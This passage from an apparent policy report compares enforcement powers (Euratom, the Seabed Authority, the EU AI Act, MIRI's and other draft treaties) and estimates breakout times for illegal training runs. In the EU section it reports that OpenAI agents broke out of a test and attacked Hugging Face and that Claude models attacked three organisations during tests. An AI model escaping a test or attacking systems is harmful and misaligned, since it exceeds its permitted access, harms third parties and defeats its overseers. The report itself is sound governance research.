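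If anyone opposes a Euratom inspection, the Commission applies for an order to enforce it from the President of the European Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. If that is too slow, the Commission can issue the order itself and get the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then get the inspectors in. When Iraq's government refused to let UN inspectors into the agriculture ministry in Baghdad in 1992, the only officials who could have let them in worked for that same government.

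### The uranium that Lingen forgot

Advanced Nuclear Fuels made fuel for power stations in Lingen, in north-west Germany, and had about 200 employees. On 8 May 1990 workers left a pallet in the wrong place and forgot about it. Its two containers held three boxes of low-enriched uranium, about 147 kg in all, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990). Three days later another employee assumed the containers were empty, replaced their radioactivity labels and sent them to the firm's American parent company. They went by lorry to Luxembourg and by cargo plane to Seattle. Nobody in Lingen noticed they were gone until the parent company found the uranium in a routine radiation check on 15 May.

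The firm told the Commission the next day. The Commission accepted that this was an accident, and a full stocktaking found a difference of only about 0.1% between the firm's records and the uranium on site. But the firm had exported nuclear material without notice, and its records had been wrong, so the Commission had been unable to track the material. It considered a warning too mild and placed the firm under administration for four months.

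Germany and the Commission had until 15 August to agree on the administrators. Germany's letter of consent is dated 15 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990), which appointed Etienne Van der Stricht and two deputies from 21 August to 21 December.

The three men could read any document, enter any office and give the managers and staff any instructions, but only about safeguards, the rules for keeping track of nuclear material. They had to check the firm's internal procedures, change them if necessary and make sure people followed them. The firm's management kept control of the rest of the business. Governments will probably accept outside administrators more readily if the job is this narrow. At an AI developer, a similar team could control how the company tests and contains its models, but not its prices or products.

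The firm appealed to the European Court of Justice on 6 October. An appeal suspends an Article 83 sanction unless the Court orders otherwise, and the Court did not order otherwise until 7 December, two weeks before the administrators' term ended. Legally, the sanction was therefore suspended for about half of the four months. The administrators apparently carried on because the firm let them. It told the judges it did not oppose the administration continuing to the end, according to the European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990).

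The firm still pursued its case, arguing that the Commission could punish only an ongoing breach and that the sanction was disproportionate. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (1993) seems to have rejected both arguments, two years after the administrators had left.

Lingen was an easy test because the firm had reported itself and agreed on the facts, and the German government had little reason to protect it. Even so, the Commission took eleven weeks to decide and fourteen to get its administrators into the plant, long enough for a developer to complete three training runs of a month each. It is unclear from the case how the administrators would have fared against managers who ignored them. They would have had to ask German officials for help, because Article 83 makes the member state responsible for enforcing the sanction.

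The European Commission has rarely used the power since. In 1992 it gave the UK Atomic Energy Authority a warning over a facility at Dounreay, according to the UK Parliament's *Euratom Treaty*. It addressed its *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) to the operator of the Sellafield nuclear site in England, and its *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021) to a Portuguese research centre.

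### Emergency orders on the ocean floor

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the International Seabed Authority control over the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A company that wants to mine there needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the Authority. The Authority can fine a contractor or suspend or end its contract, but it must first give the contractor a reasonable chance to go to court. The convention created a special chamber for such disputes at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg.

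If mining threatens serious harm to the marine environment, the Authority's Council of 36 states can order the contractor to change or suspend its operations without waiting for the court. Before the Council meets, the Secretary-General can take temporary measures that last for up to 90 days or until the Council decides.

If a contractor ignores an order, the Authority's exploration rules also let the Council take the necessary measures itself or arrange for someone else to take them. Before testing its mining equipment, a contractor must guarantee that it has the money and the technical means to comply promptly with an emergency order. An AI authority could similarly require a developer to show, before a large training run, that it could stop the run and secure the saved copies of the model. The developer might also have to give an outside party the means to do both.

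The Council appears never to have issued an emergency order. The Secretary-General used his temporary power in November 2023, but against protesters. Greenpeace activists had boarded a ship doing research for a contractor in the Pacific, and he told them to get off and stay 500 metres away. The contractor also went to a court in Amsterdam, which ordered the activists off the ship but let them go on protesting around it. Police could enforce the court's order, whereas the Authority has no patrol boats to enforce its own.

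### The American route around the Authority

The United States never joined the convention, and its own 1980 law treats deep-sea mining beyond national waters as a freedom of the high seas. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific. The company already had exploration contracts with the Seabed Authority through two other subsidiaries, which Nauru and Tonga sponsored.

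The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, objected that nobody could lawfully mine the area without the Authority's permission. In July 2025 its Council asked its legal and technical experts to find out whether contractors were meeting their obligations. The American government went ahead, and in January 2026 it let companies apply to explore and mine through a single procedure, and the company filed a new application covering about 65,000 square kilometres.

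The Council cannot send an emergency order to the American subsidiary, because it has no contract with the Authority and no member state sponsors it. The Council can punish the sister companies that do have contracts, but this deters the parent company only as long as it values those contracts more than an American permit.

The Authority's members have more leverage than the Authority does. The convention forbids them to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules, and they can put pressure on the partners a mining company needs. The Metals Company used a ship belonging to Allseas, a Swiss-based contractor, for its mining trials, and a Japanese smelter for its processing trials. Switzerland and Japan are both members, so they could tell their own companies not to work with it. But they would have to be willing to antagonise the United States to support the Authority, and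 The Metals Company could look for American partners instead.

An AI developer could similarly avoid the AI authority's control if the United States stayed outside an AI treaty. The developer could give up its licence from the authority and train under American law. The authority would then have to ask the members that supply the developer's chips, customers or staff to act.

### What Brussels can order an AI company to do

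The EU already has a law of this kind in force for AI. Its AI Act of 2024 covers any provider, wherever it is based, that sells or offers general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office by inspecting models, restricting access to the market and fining providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

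| Power | How it works | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | The Commission asks for documents and can fine a company for a misleading answer | Yes, since 24 August |
| Evaluate a model | Its experts test the model and can demand technical access, including to source code | No use announced |
| Restrict or recall | It can order a provider to reduce a risk, limit sales or take a model off the market | No use announced |
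| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No use announced |

The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. That is a serious sum for most firms, but perhaps not for one that expects to build the most powerful model before its competitors do.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than thirty providers and covered safety and copyright, according to the TIC's en la Web blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

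In the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. More pointed questions followed in the autumn. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the AI Office had asked both companies how many such incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The threat of fines cannot make a company report incidents it does not know about.

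Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still at the first step of enforcement, which is a normal pace for a regulator. Virkkunen told reporters that information requests always come first.

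### The test that went wrong before the product existed

The Act might not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents were in tests. Some lawyers therefore think it applies only to models already on sale, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the outlet that the EU would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This seems sensible as policy, but it is much less clear that the Court would accept it, because an escaped agent is not a product anyone has offered for sale.

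The Act touches on training in only one place, where it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10^25 FLOP of training compute. But the Commission cannot order a company to stop a training run in Texas. It can only keep the finished model out of Europe, which would not help if the danger came from the training itself or from a model the company kept for its own use.

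*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions without a developer at the frontier: the EU and nineteen countries. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. The European AI Office is the clear exception, since it can issue an order or a fine after an evaluation.

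### Would the companies rather leave Europe?

The Commission's orders work as long as a company wants European customers. A national regulator's order worked the same way in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service within a month. In January 2025 the same authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so Italians could still download and run the model themselves.

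These cases concerned privacy, and OpenAI could satisfy the regulator without changing how it trained its models. A company that has to choose between the European market and its next model might decide differently, or it might try to keep both by offering Europeans an older model.

It is also uncertain how much European rules change a company's behaviour elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report two views. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra safety documents only for Europe, because the documents are cheap compared with the model. The other is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety measures in the model itself, and a separate European version would cost too much. The second view seems more plausible for the most powerful models, if the Commission enforces the code. Jianyun Huang writes in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog,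 2026) that the EU AI Act's hoped-for influence abroad has yet to appear, but he wrote in July, before the Commission could fine anyone.

The EU must also be willing to use its powers. Newsit expects that investigations could worsen relations with the United States, since Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement, which suggests that the groups didn't take it for granted.

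A larger group of countries would be harder to leave or bully. Under LaForge and Orr's proposal for a combined market, summarised by PYMNTS, middle powers would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system, so that a company could not give each regulator a different account. LaForge and Orr hope for a common safety agenda by the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. Every member would have to refuse a model that its own businesses wanted, and the first to make an exception would gain.

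### Could a worldwide body do the same?

A court would be the easiest part of the seabed system to copy. The seabed convention gives companies a chamber where they can challenge the Authority, and member states must enforce that chamber's decisions like judgments of their own highest courts. An AI authority whose orders nobody could appeal would risk having national judges block their enforcement. When the UN Security Council puts people and companies on sanctions lists, governments freeze their assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled one such freeze, imposed by the EU on the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, because he had never had a proper chance to answer the case against him.

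A worldwide body has no market of its own to shut a company out of, but its members could bar companies from theirs on its behalf. Civil aviation works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards but cannot compel any airline to follow them. The United States, however, checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to those standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023. An AI authority could likewise certify models or developers and leave its members to bar those without certification. It would then depend on the members with the most valuable markets, the largest of which is the United States.

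The officials who carry out an order are the hardest part to replace. In Lingen they would have been German, and Germany had accepted Euratom's powers decades earlier. The Commission can act against an American AI company without US consent, but only inside the EU. A worldwide authority would need help from American officials, backed by American law, to enter a data centre in Texas or put administrators in charge of a developer's safety procedures in California. Even if the United States joined the authority, that might not be enough. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind a Texas court because no American law gave the judgment domestic force, even though the United States had agreed by treaty to comply with such judgments.

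Congress could pass such a law for an AI treaty. It would probably insist on an exemption for military work, as Euratom's members did for material meant for defence. A government could then protect a favoured developer by moving that company's training runs into a defence programme.

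## What powers do current treaty drafts give an AI authority?

No government has adopted a treaty that creates an AI authority, but researchers have drafted several. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI, for decades if necessary.

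*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two versions set nearly the same rules for developers but differ greatly in who decides whether someone has broken them. The earlier version relies on a new agency and the votes of fifteen states, while the later one relies on the United States and China.

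### What MIRI's agreement would prohibit

Under the later version, anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the coalition. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval and have to accept monitoring. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. That limit is a hundredth of the computation 100,000 H100s can do in a month, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025.

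Owners could keep running those older models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Many of the models have public weights, so nobody can stop people from running their own copies. Training above that limit is easier to prevent because it takes many chips, which inspectors have some chance of finding.

Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have about as much computing power as a well-funded university lab. They would need about two years to reach the illegal level of computation. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners would need permission to move chips, and states outside the coalition would normally get no chips.

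The coalition would use inspectors, cameras and power meters to check whether chips at the declared sites were running a finished model or training a new one. If its technical staff could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This rule is strong because an owner would gain nothing by hiding the evidence. The IAEA's Board used similar reasoning in 2025 when it found Iran in breach without proof of a bomb programme.

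The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no inspector could test for. Both versions therefore presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build it, so no one would have to prove what a developer was trying to build. Baruch's plan for atomic energy had the same advantage.

The coalition would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of its previous level each year, so a fixed limit on training would soon permit dangerous models. Each member would have to punish offending researchers and companies under its own law. In this respect the coalition would be more like the OPCW, which leaves governments to punish companies, than like Euratom.

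The agreement controls training much more tightly than the use of finished models. Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 could do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. But they warned that monitoring would become harder the longer models kept improving before an agreement took effect, and models have improved a great deal since then.

### Washington and Beijing in charge

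A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of collecting declarations, coordinating inspections and keeping a list of permitted training methods. It could pause a declared training run if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". An Executive Council would appoint the Director-General, who runs the technical body, and would approve inspections of suspected sites. The United States and China would be the Council's only members at the start. They could admit others, though MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" these two.

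Under the agreement, the Council can act only if all its members agree, and any member can veto a decision of the technical body.

The agreement is much stricter with developers who report their runs than with those who hide them under a superpower's protection. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site and approve in writing before a reported run of, say, 10^23 FLOP can start, so either government can prevent it anywhere in the coalition. If a developer hides a run, the coalition can inspect the site only if both governments agree, so either one can block the inspection.

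The pause order is also limited. It is meant for runs that the technical body is already monitoring, and the United States could veto a pause on a run in Texas. A member state that discovers an illegal, undeclared run must report it and stop it.

Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on each Director-General, who would serve a four-year term. The draft names no deputy to take over if they fail to agree, so either government could leave the post empty, as Washington did in Trieste. Nobody could then change the training limits at once when waiting would be dangerous, because only the Director-General has that power. Either government could also hold up the budget, which the Council's members would fund.

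The Council is much closer to the Cold War arms treaties that Scher and colleagues cite than to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which they also compare it. The Board has 35 members, and in September 2026 it referred Iran to the Security Council even though Russia and China voted against the referral. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other and neither could outvote the other. The treaty shows that two rivals can keep such a bargain for a long time while both want it, but it ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

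### How the earlier draft differs

In the website's *Article III*, an International Superintelligence Agency has its own secretariat and answers to a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and the member states elect the other ten.

| Power | Website draft | MIRI's agreement of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect suspected sites | The agency's own officials | Inspectors whom the accused and the accuser both accept |
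| Approve a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both sign |
| Pause a declared run | The agency | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it |
| Order a challenge inspection | A majority of the council | The United States and China together |
| Appoint the Director-General | Two-thirds of the council | The United States and China together |
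| See what developers report | The agency, which tells members only if it finds a violation | The technical body, which passes everything to Washington and Beijing |

Under the website's *Article IV*, a developer who hears nothing for 30 days may start training. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, but the developer's government can appeal if the delays become excessive. In the later version, the developer must wait for two signatures, with no deadline and no appeal. A Chinese inspector could hold up a Japanese company's training run indefinitely without giving a reason, after the company had already shown its code to the Chinese government.

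The agency in the earlier draft would also investigate people itself. Under *Article IX* on the website, it could interview AI researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to work on restricted topics. The November draft instead provides for interviews and auditors supplied by the United States and China, and drops the word "whereabouts". Critics expect such treaties to favour authoritarian rule, which is understandable even with the milder version.

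Scher and colleagues changed the structure because they think a country's power in the agreement should match its power in the world. No agreement on AI can succeed without the United States and China, both will want to verify it with their own intelligence agencies, and a small council can change the rules quickly. The change is a sensible way to get the two governments to sign, but it removes most of the authority's power over them. Under the website draft, the American government could lose a vote about an American data centre, which is the draft's main attraction for other countries and presumably why no American government would accept it.

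Countries that joined later would have little influence under the November version. The Council could amend the agreement without their consent, and a conference held every three years could only review how the agreement was working. Their main reason to join would be access to chips. Taiwan is the hardest case, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement like the one under which Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors. But those inspectors come from the IAEA, and Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome Chinese officials into its chip plants.

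### Inspections that the accused can block

Both versions include challenge inspections modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member with credible information about an illegal training run could request one. The accused state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, much sooner than under the Convention. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search anyone who left.

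The faster timetable is an improvement, but both versions drop the convention's best feature, which is that a chemical inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it. Under the website's *Article X*, an AI inspection needs the votes of a majority of the AI authority's council. The November version requires consensus and doesn't make a Council member abstain when it is the accused, so each superpower could veto an inspection of its own territory.

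The accused state also has to approve the inspectors. The coalition would keep lists of acceptable people, but both versions seem to let a state reject names after the council has ordered an inspection. By contrast, a state can object to chemical weapons inspectors only when the OPCW proposes them, and it cannot remove anyone from a team once it knows the team is coming. An AI treaty could copy this rule quite easily.

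Neither version allows more than 20 challenge inspections a year in one country. That may be enough for large sites, since Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find, and a country that hid chips in small clusters could have far more suspicious buildings than the coalition could visit.

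The coalition would have no spies or satellites, so it would rely on what governments and whistleblowers told it. The agreement would void contract terms that limit such reports, including non-disclosure clauses, and would oblige members to offer whistleblowers asylum or similar protection. It would also require the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it has. Other members would know this when they joined, whereas UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection body in Iraq, lost much of its reputation over reports that Washington had secretly used its work for espionage.

 

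Members could ask for less foreign access to data centres that matter for national security, with more automatic monitoring to make up for it. A government that wanted to shelter a developer would have a reason to claim that the developer's data centre matters for national security.

### Penalties and withdrawal

A member that suspects a breach first asks the other state for an explanation. That state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer does not satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council decides whether there was a violation. It can then demand closer monitoring, tell the offender to give up AI chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the agreement calls "protective actions", up to and including military strikes.

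The Council cannot fine anyone and has no court to hear appeals. It has nobody to collect the chips, so an offender would have to hand them over or other members would have to take them. It also relies on states to impose sanctions. Under the earlier draft, according to the website's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, the council could also take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, but a permanent member that breached the treaty could veto Security Council action.

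A member can leave with 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before leaving, it must ship its larger chip clusters and its chip-making machines out of the country or destroy them under supervision, which for the United States would mean dismantling most of an industry. The website's *Article XV* has the same terms.

A government that left the treaty to build a bigger model would not comply with this clause. North Korea did not give up its plutonium when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions that followed did not stop it. The clause would still have some use, since a state that gave notice and kept its chips would be in open breach for up to a year while still a member. Other governments would have that time to respond and could not claim to be surprised.

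Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option that they left out of their draft agreement, in which the United States and China would fit each other's data centres with switches that let either government permanently shut down the other's chips. They also suggest locks that would stop new chips from working unless several governments kept approving them. The agreement itself provides only for remote switches that the Executive Council might use, so both governments would have to agree. With devices like these, inspectors would not have to get past local police to shut down chips. But the mutual switches would work only on declared chips, current chips are probably not secure enough for them, and each government would have to trust the other not to use them during an unrelated crisis.

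MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. In the sequence it outlines, the two powers would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels and warn each other of major training runs, and later negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. By November 2026 they had agreed on a channel for incidents but had not announced a system for notifying each other of training runs.

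### Treaties with a lighter authority

Miotti and Wasil drafted a shorter treaty in 2023, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Like MIRI's, its central rule is a ban on training above an agreed amount of computation. Members would also prepare emergency plans and protect whistleblowers. But the treaty only commits them to negotiate over an agency that would enforce the cap, so a government could get credit for signing and then object to every proposal for the agency.

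*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, proposes a treaty that would let large training runs continue under certain conditions. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

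This arrangement has a practical advantage over MIRI's agreement, because several of the institutes already exist and employ people who know how to test AI models. Their independence is less certain, because each belongs to a government. An American institute could pause an American company only if American law allowed it. China was not among the ten founding members when the existing network first met in November 2024, and a pause ordered by a network without China would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

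*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. If this is right, proving a breach would be less of an obstacle for any of these treaties, though someone would still have to be willing to act on the proof.

### Treaties that work through trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify states instead of companies. A state would qualify by regulating its developers to an agreed standard. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. American aviation officials already treat foreign airlines in much the same way.

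The organisation would need no police, because customs officers in the member states would enforce its decisions. It would also not give direct orders to any company. However, the scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a training run inside a defence programme. The import ban could also be very hard to apply once companies use AI to write software, design parts and answer customers, because officials would have to know which AI had contributed to each product.

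Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal focuses on chips, which are relatively easy to recognise at a border. An International AI Agency would check national rules for frontier AI, and under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without approved rules could not import advanced chips. Belfield compares this arrangement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement would give the few countries in the chip supply chain a great deal of power over other countries, but not over one another.

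A chip embargo would also take time to limit a state's AI development. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips typically last only a few years, but that is much longer than a month-long training run. A state that lost its supply today could finish several large models on the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues therefore want tighter control over chip-making machines, since a country that acquired those and then left the agreement could supply itself for many years.

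### Building the AI together

A joint project would give an AI authority the most power. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes one based on Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The partners would own the project that develops the most advanced models, rather than inspect rivals that develop them.

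Intelsat's voting rules favored its strongest member, the American partner Comsat, without giving it complete control. Comsat started with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed its support and that of other partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. A later agreement capped any member's share at 40%. The United States had a good reason to accept partners, since a worldwide satellite network needed ground stations and customers abroad.

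The managers of such a project could order a pause themselves. They would employ the engineers and hold the passwords, so they would not need a company's permission or have to wait for a challenge inspection. They would still depend on the country hosting the data centres, though the partners could spread these among several countries, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for atomic plants.

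The project alone would not stop outsiders from building advanced AI. Intelsat's members had to consult it before they used a competing international system, but they could use one even if it objected, and many eventually did. A monopoly on advanced AI would need a binding ban on competitors, and therefore inspections and penalties much like those in the other drafts.

Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it was too early to tell whether the most feasible approach is to limit the spread of AI technology, verify how states use it or create an international monopoly. That still seems right, partly because no government has tried any of these approaches.

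### What happens when inspectors are refused entry?

Suppose that the United States and China have both joined whichever treaty is in force, and that an American company is training a model above 10^24 FLOP in an undeclared data centre in Nevada. China's intelligence services notice the site's electricity use, and its government wants inspectors inside. The American government would rather let the training run finish.

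| Decision | MIRI's agreement | Website draft | Certification of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send inspectors | Washington and Beijing must agree | A majority of the 15-member council | American regulators inspect the company, and the organisation assesses the regulators |
| Find a breach after a refusal | Washington and Beijing must agree | A majority of the council | The organisation, by withdrawing the American certificate |
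| Stop the run | American authorities | American authorities | American authorities |
| Punish | Members, if the Council calls for sanctions | Members, or the UN if nobody vetoes | Members, by limiting trade |

Under MIRI's agreement, the United States could block the inspection by voting against it, which would leave the Council without consensus. If the United States agreed to the inspection but guards then turned the inspectors away, the Council would still need American support to declare the refusal a violation. Without that support, the coalition would make no official finding, even though China would know that something was wrong.

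The website draft would get further, because eight votes could send inspectors to Nevada even if the United States objected. The American government could then reject the proposed inspectors one after another or refuse them entry to the site. A majority could condemn the refusal and call for sanctions. The United States would then be in roughly the position Iran was in after the Board's finding in 2025, with a public judgment against it and no inspectors on the site. However, it would be far more able than Iran to retaliate against anyone who imposed sanctions.

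Certification would probably be slower still, since assessing a country's regulators takes longer than visiting one building. If the organisation withdrew the certificate, members would have to turn away American goods and services made with AI. They would also have to stop selling chips or their components to the United States, whose companies design most chips. Some members might do so for a few months, but it is hard to believe that many would do so for years over one data centre.

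The result changes if the data centre is in Brazil. Brazil would have no seat on MIRI's Executive Council at the start, so the United States and China could order the inspection within hours and find a breach as soon as Brazilian police refused to let the inspectors in. They could also cut off Brazil's supply of chips. The website draft would require eight votes for the same steps, and certification would threaten Brazil because it has to import its advanced chips. Brazil could still keep the inspectors out for a while, but all three proposals would give it good reason to let them in.

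All three treaties would thus work better against Brazil than against the United States, and the difference is greatest in MIRI's agreement, which has the strictest limits. In the Nevada case, China would have run out of procedures that the United States could not block. Its one remaining option under the text would be protective action against the site, which a member with credible evidence may take without asking the Council first.

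## How quickly and how severely must an authority be able to respond?

In the Nevada case, the American government only has to keep inspectors out until the training run is over. The time it needs to finish the run is the breakout time, and within that time the authority must notice the breach, decide what to do and get someone there to shut the run down. Baruch thought a country that seized one of his Authority's plants might need a year to build a bomb. An illegal training run could take three days or five years, depending mostly on the number of chips.

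If the authority is too slow to stop a training run, it has to rely on the threat of punishment, and the punishment may have to be several times larger than the prize.

### How long would an illegal run take?

The figures in this section are illustrations, not forecasts. At 40% of the 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second that Scher and colleagues give for an H100, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The limit in MIRI's agreement is 10^24 FLOP, so 1,000 chips would reach it in

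10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The table repeats the sum for other numbers of chips. Its third column assumes that training methods keep improving threefold a year, so that after three years a violator needs only a twenty-seventh of the computation.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time for the same capability three years later | Chance of finding the site, according to Scher and colleagues |
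|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 67 days | Poor |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | 11 days | Fairly poor |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 26 hours | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2.6 hours | Probably good |

The estimate of five years for 16 chips may be too long. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and 50% utilization of the chips. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. If the assumptions hold, all the times in the table shrink by a factor of about 2.5, and 1,000 chips need only 12 days.

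A violator has to choose between speed and secrecy. With 10,000 chips, a prohibited training run would take three days, but intelligence services would probably notice the building long before the chips were switched on. Sixteen chips would fit in a back room, but the run would take years. Sites with around 1,000 chips are the most worrying today, because they could finish the run within a month and inspectors might not find them. If training efficiency keeps improving, clusters of 100 chips will soon be just as worrying.

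MIRI's agreement sets strict deadlines for explaining a suspected breach and then admitting inspectors, but even these add up to six days, plus the time the Council takes to decide. By then, 1,000 chips would have completed about a fifth of the run, while 10,000 chips could have completed it twice.

Reaching 10^24 FLOP is not a catastrophe in itself, since dozens of existing models have passed that level. A violator who wanted a model much more powerful than today's best might need 10^26 FLOP or more, which would take 10,000 chips over nine months and give the authority far longer to respond. But nobody can say in advance how much computation makes a model dangerous, so it would be unwise to plan on having that much time.

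### How fast is the breakout time shrinking?

The threefold yearly gain comes from a 2024 study of 2012 to 2023, led by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. Estimates vary widely, and compounding over three years magnifies the differences.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time on 16 chips after three years |
|---|---|
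| 1.5-fold | 18 months |
| 3-fold | 67 days |
| 6-fold | 8 days |
| 16-fold | 11 hours |
| 60-fold | 12 minutes |

The sixfold figure is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then estimated how much less computation newer models needed to reach the same point on it. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, they had to know how much a model improves when its developer changes only the computation. They had enough data for just three families of models, all of them Meta's Llama models. Two families implied yearly gains of four- to fivefold, and the third implied a twentyfold gain, which Ho and colleagues themselves doubt.

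The two highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how little computation later developers needed to match what others had already achieved between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. This is a good objection because developers can eliminate that waste only once, so it is unrealistic to expect 16 chips to train a model of today's 10^24 FLOP class in 12 minutes.

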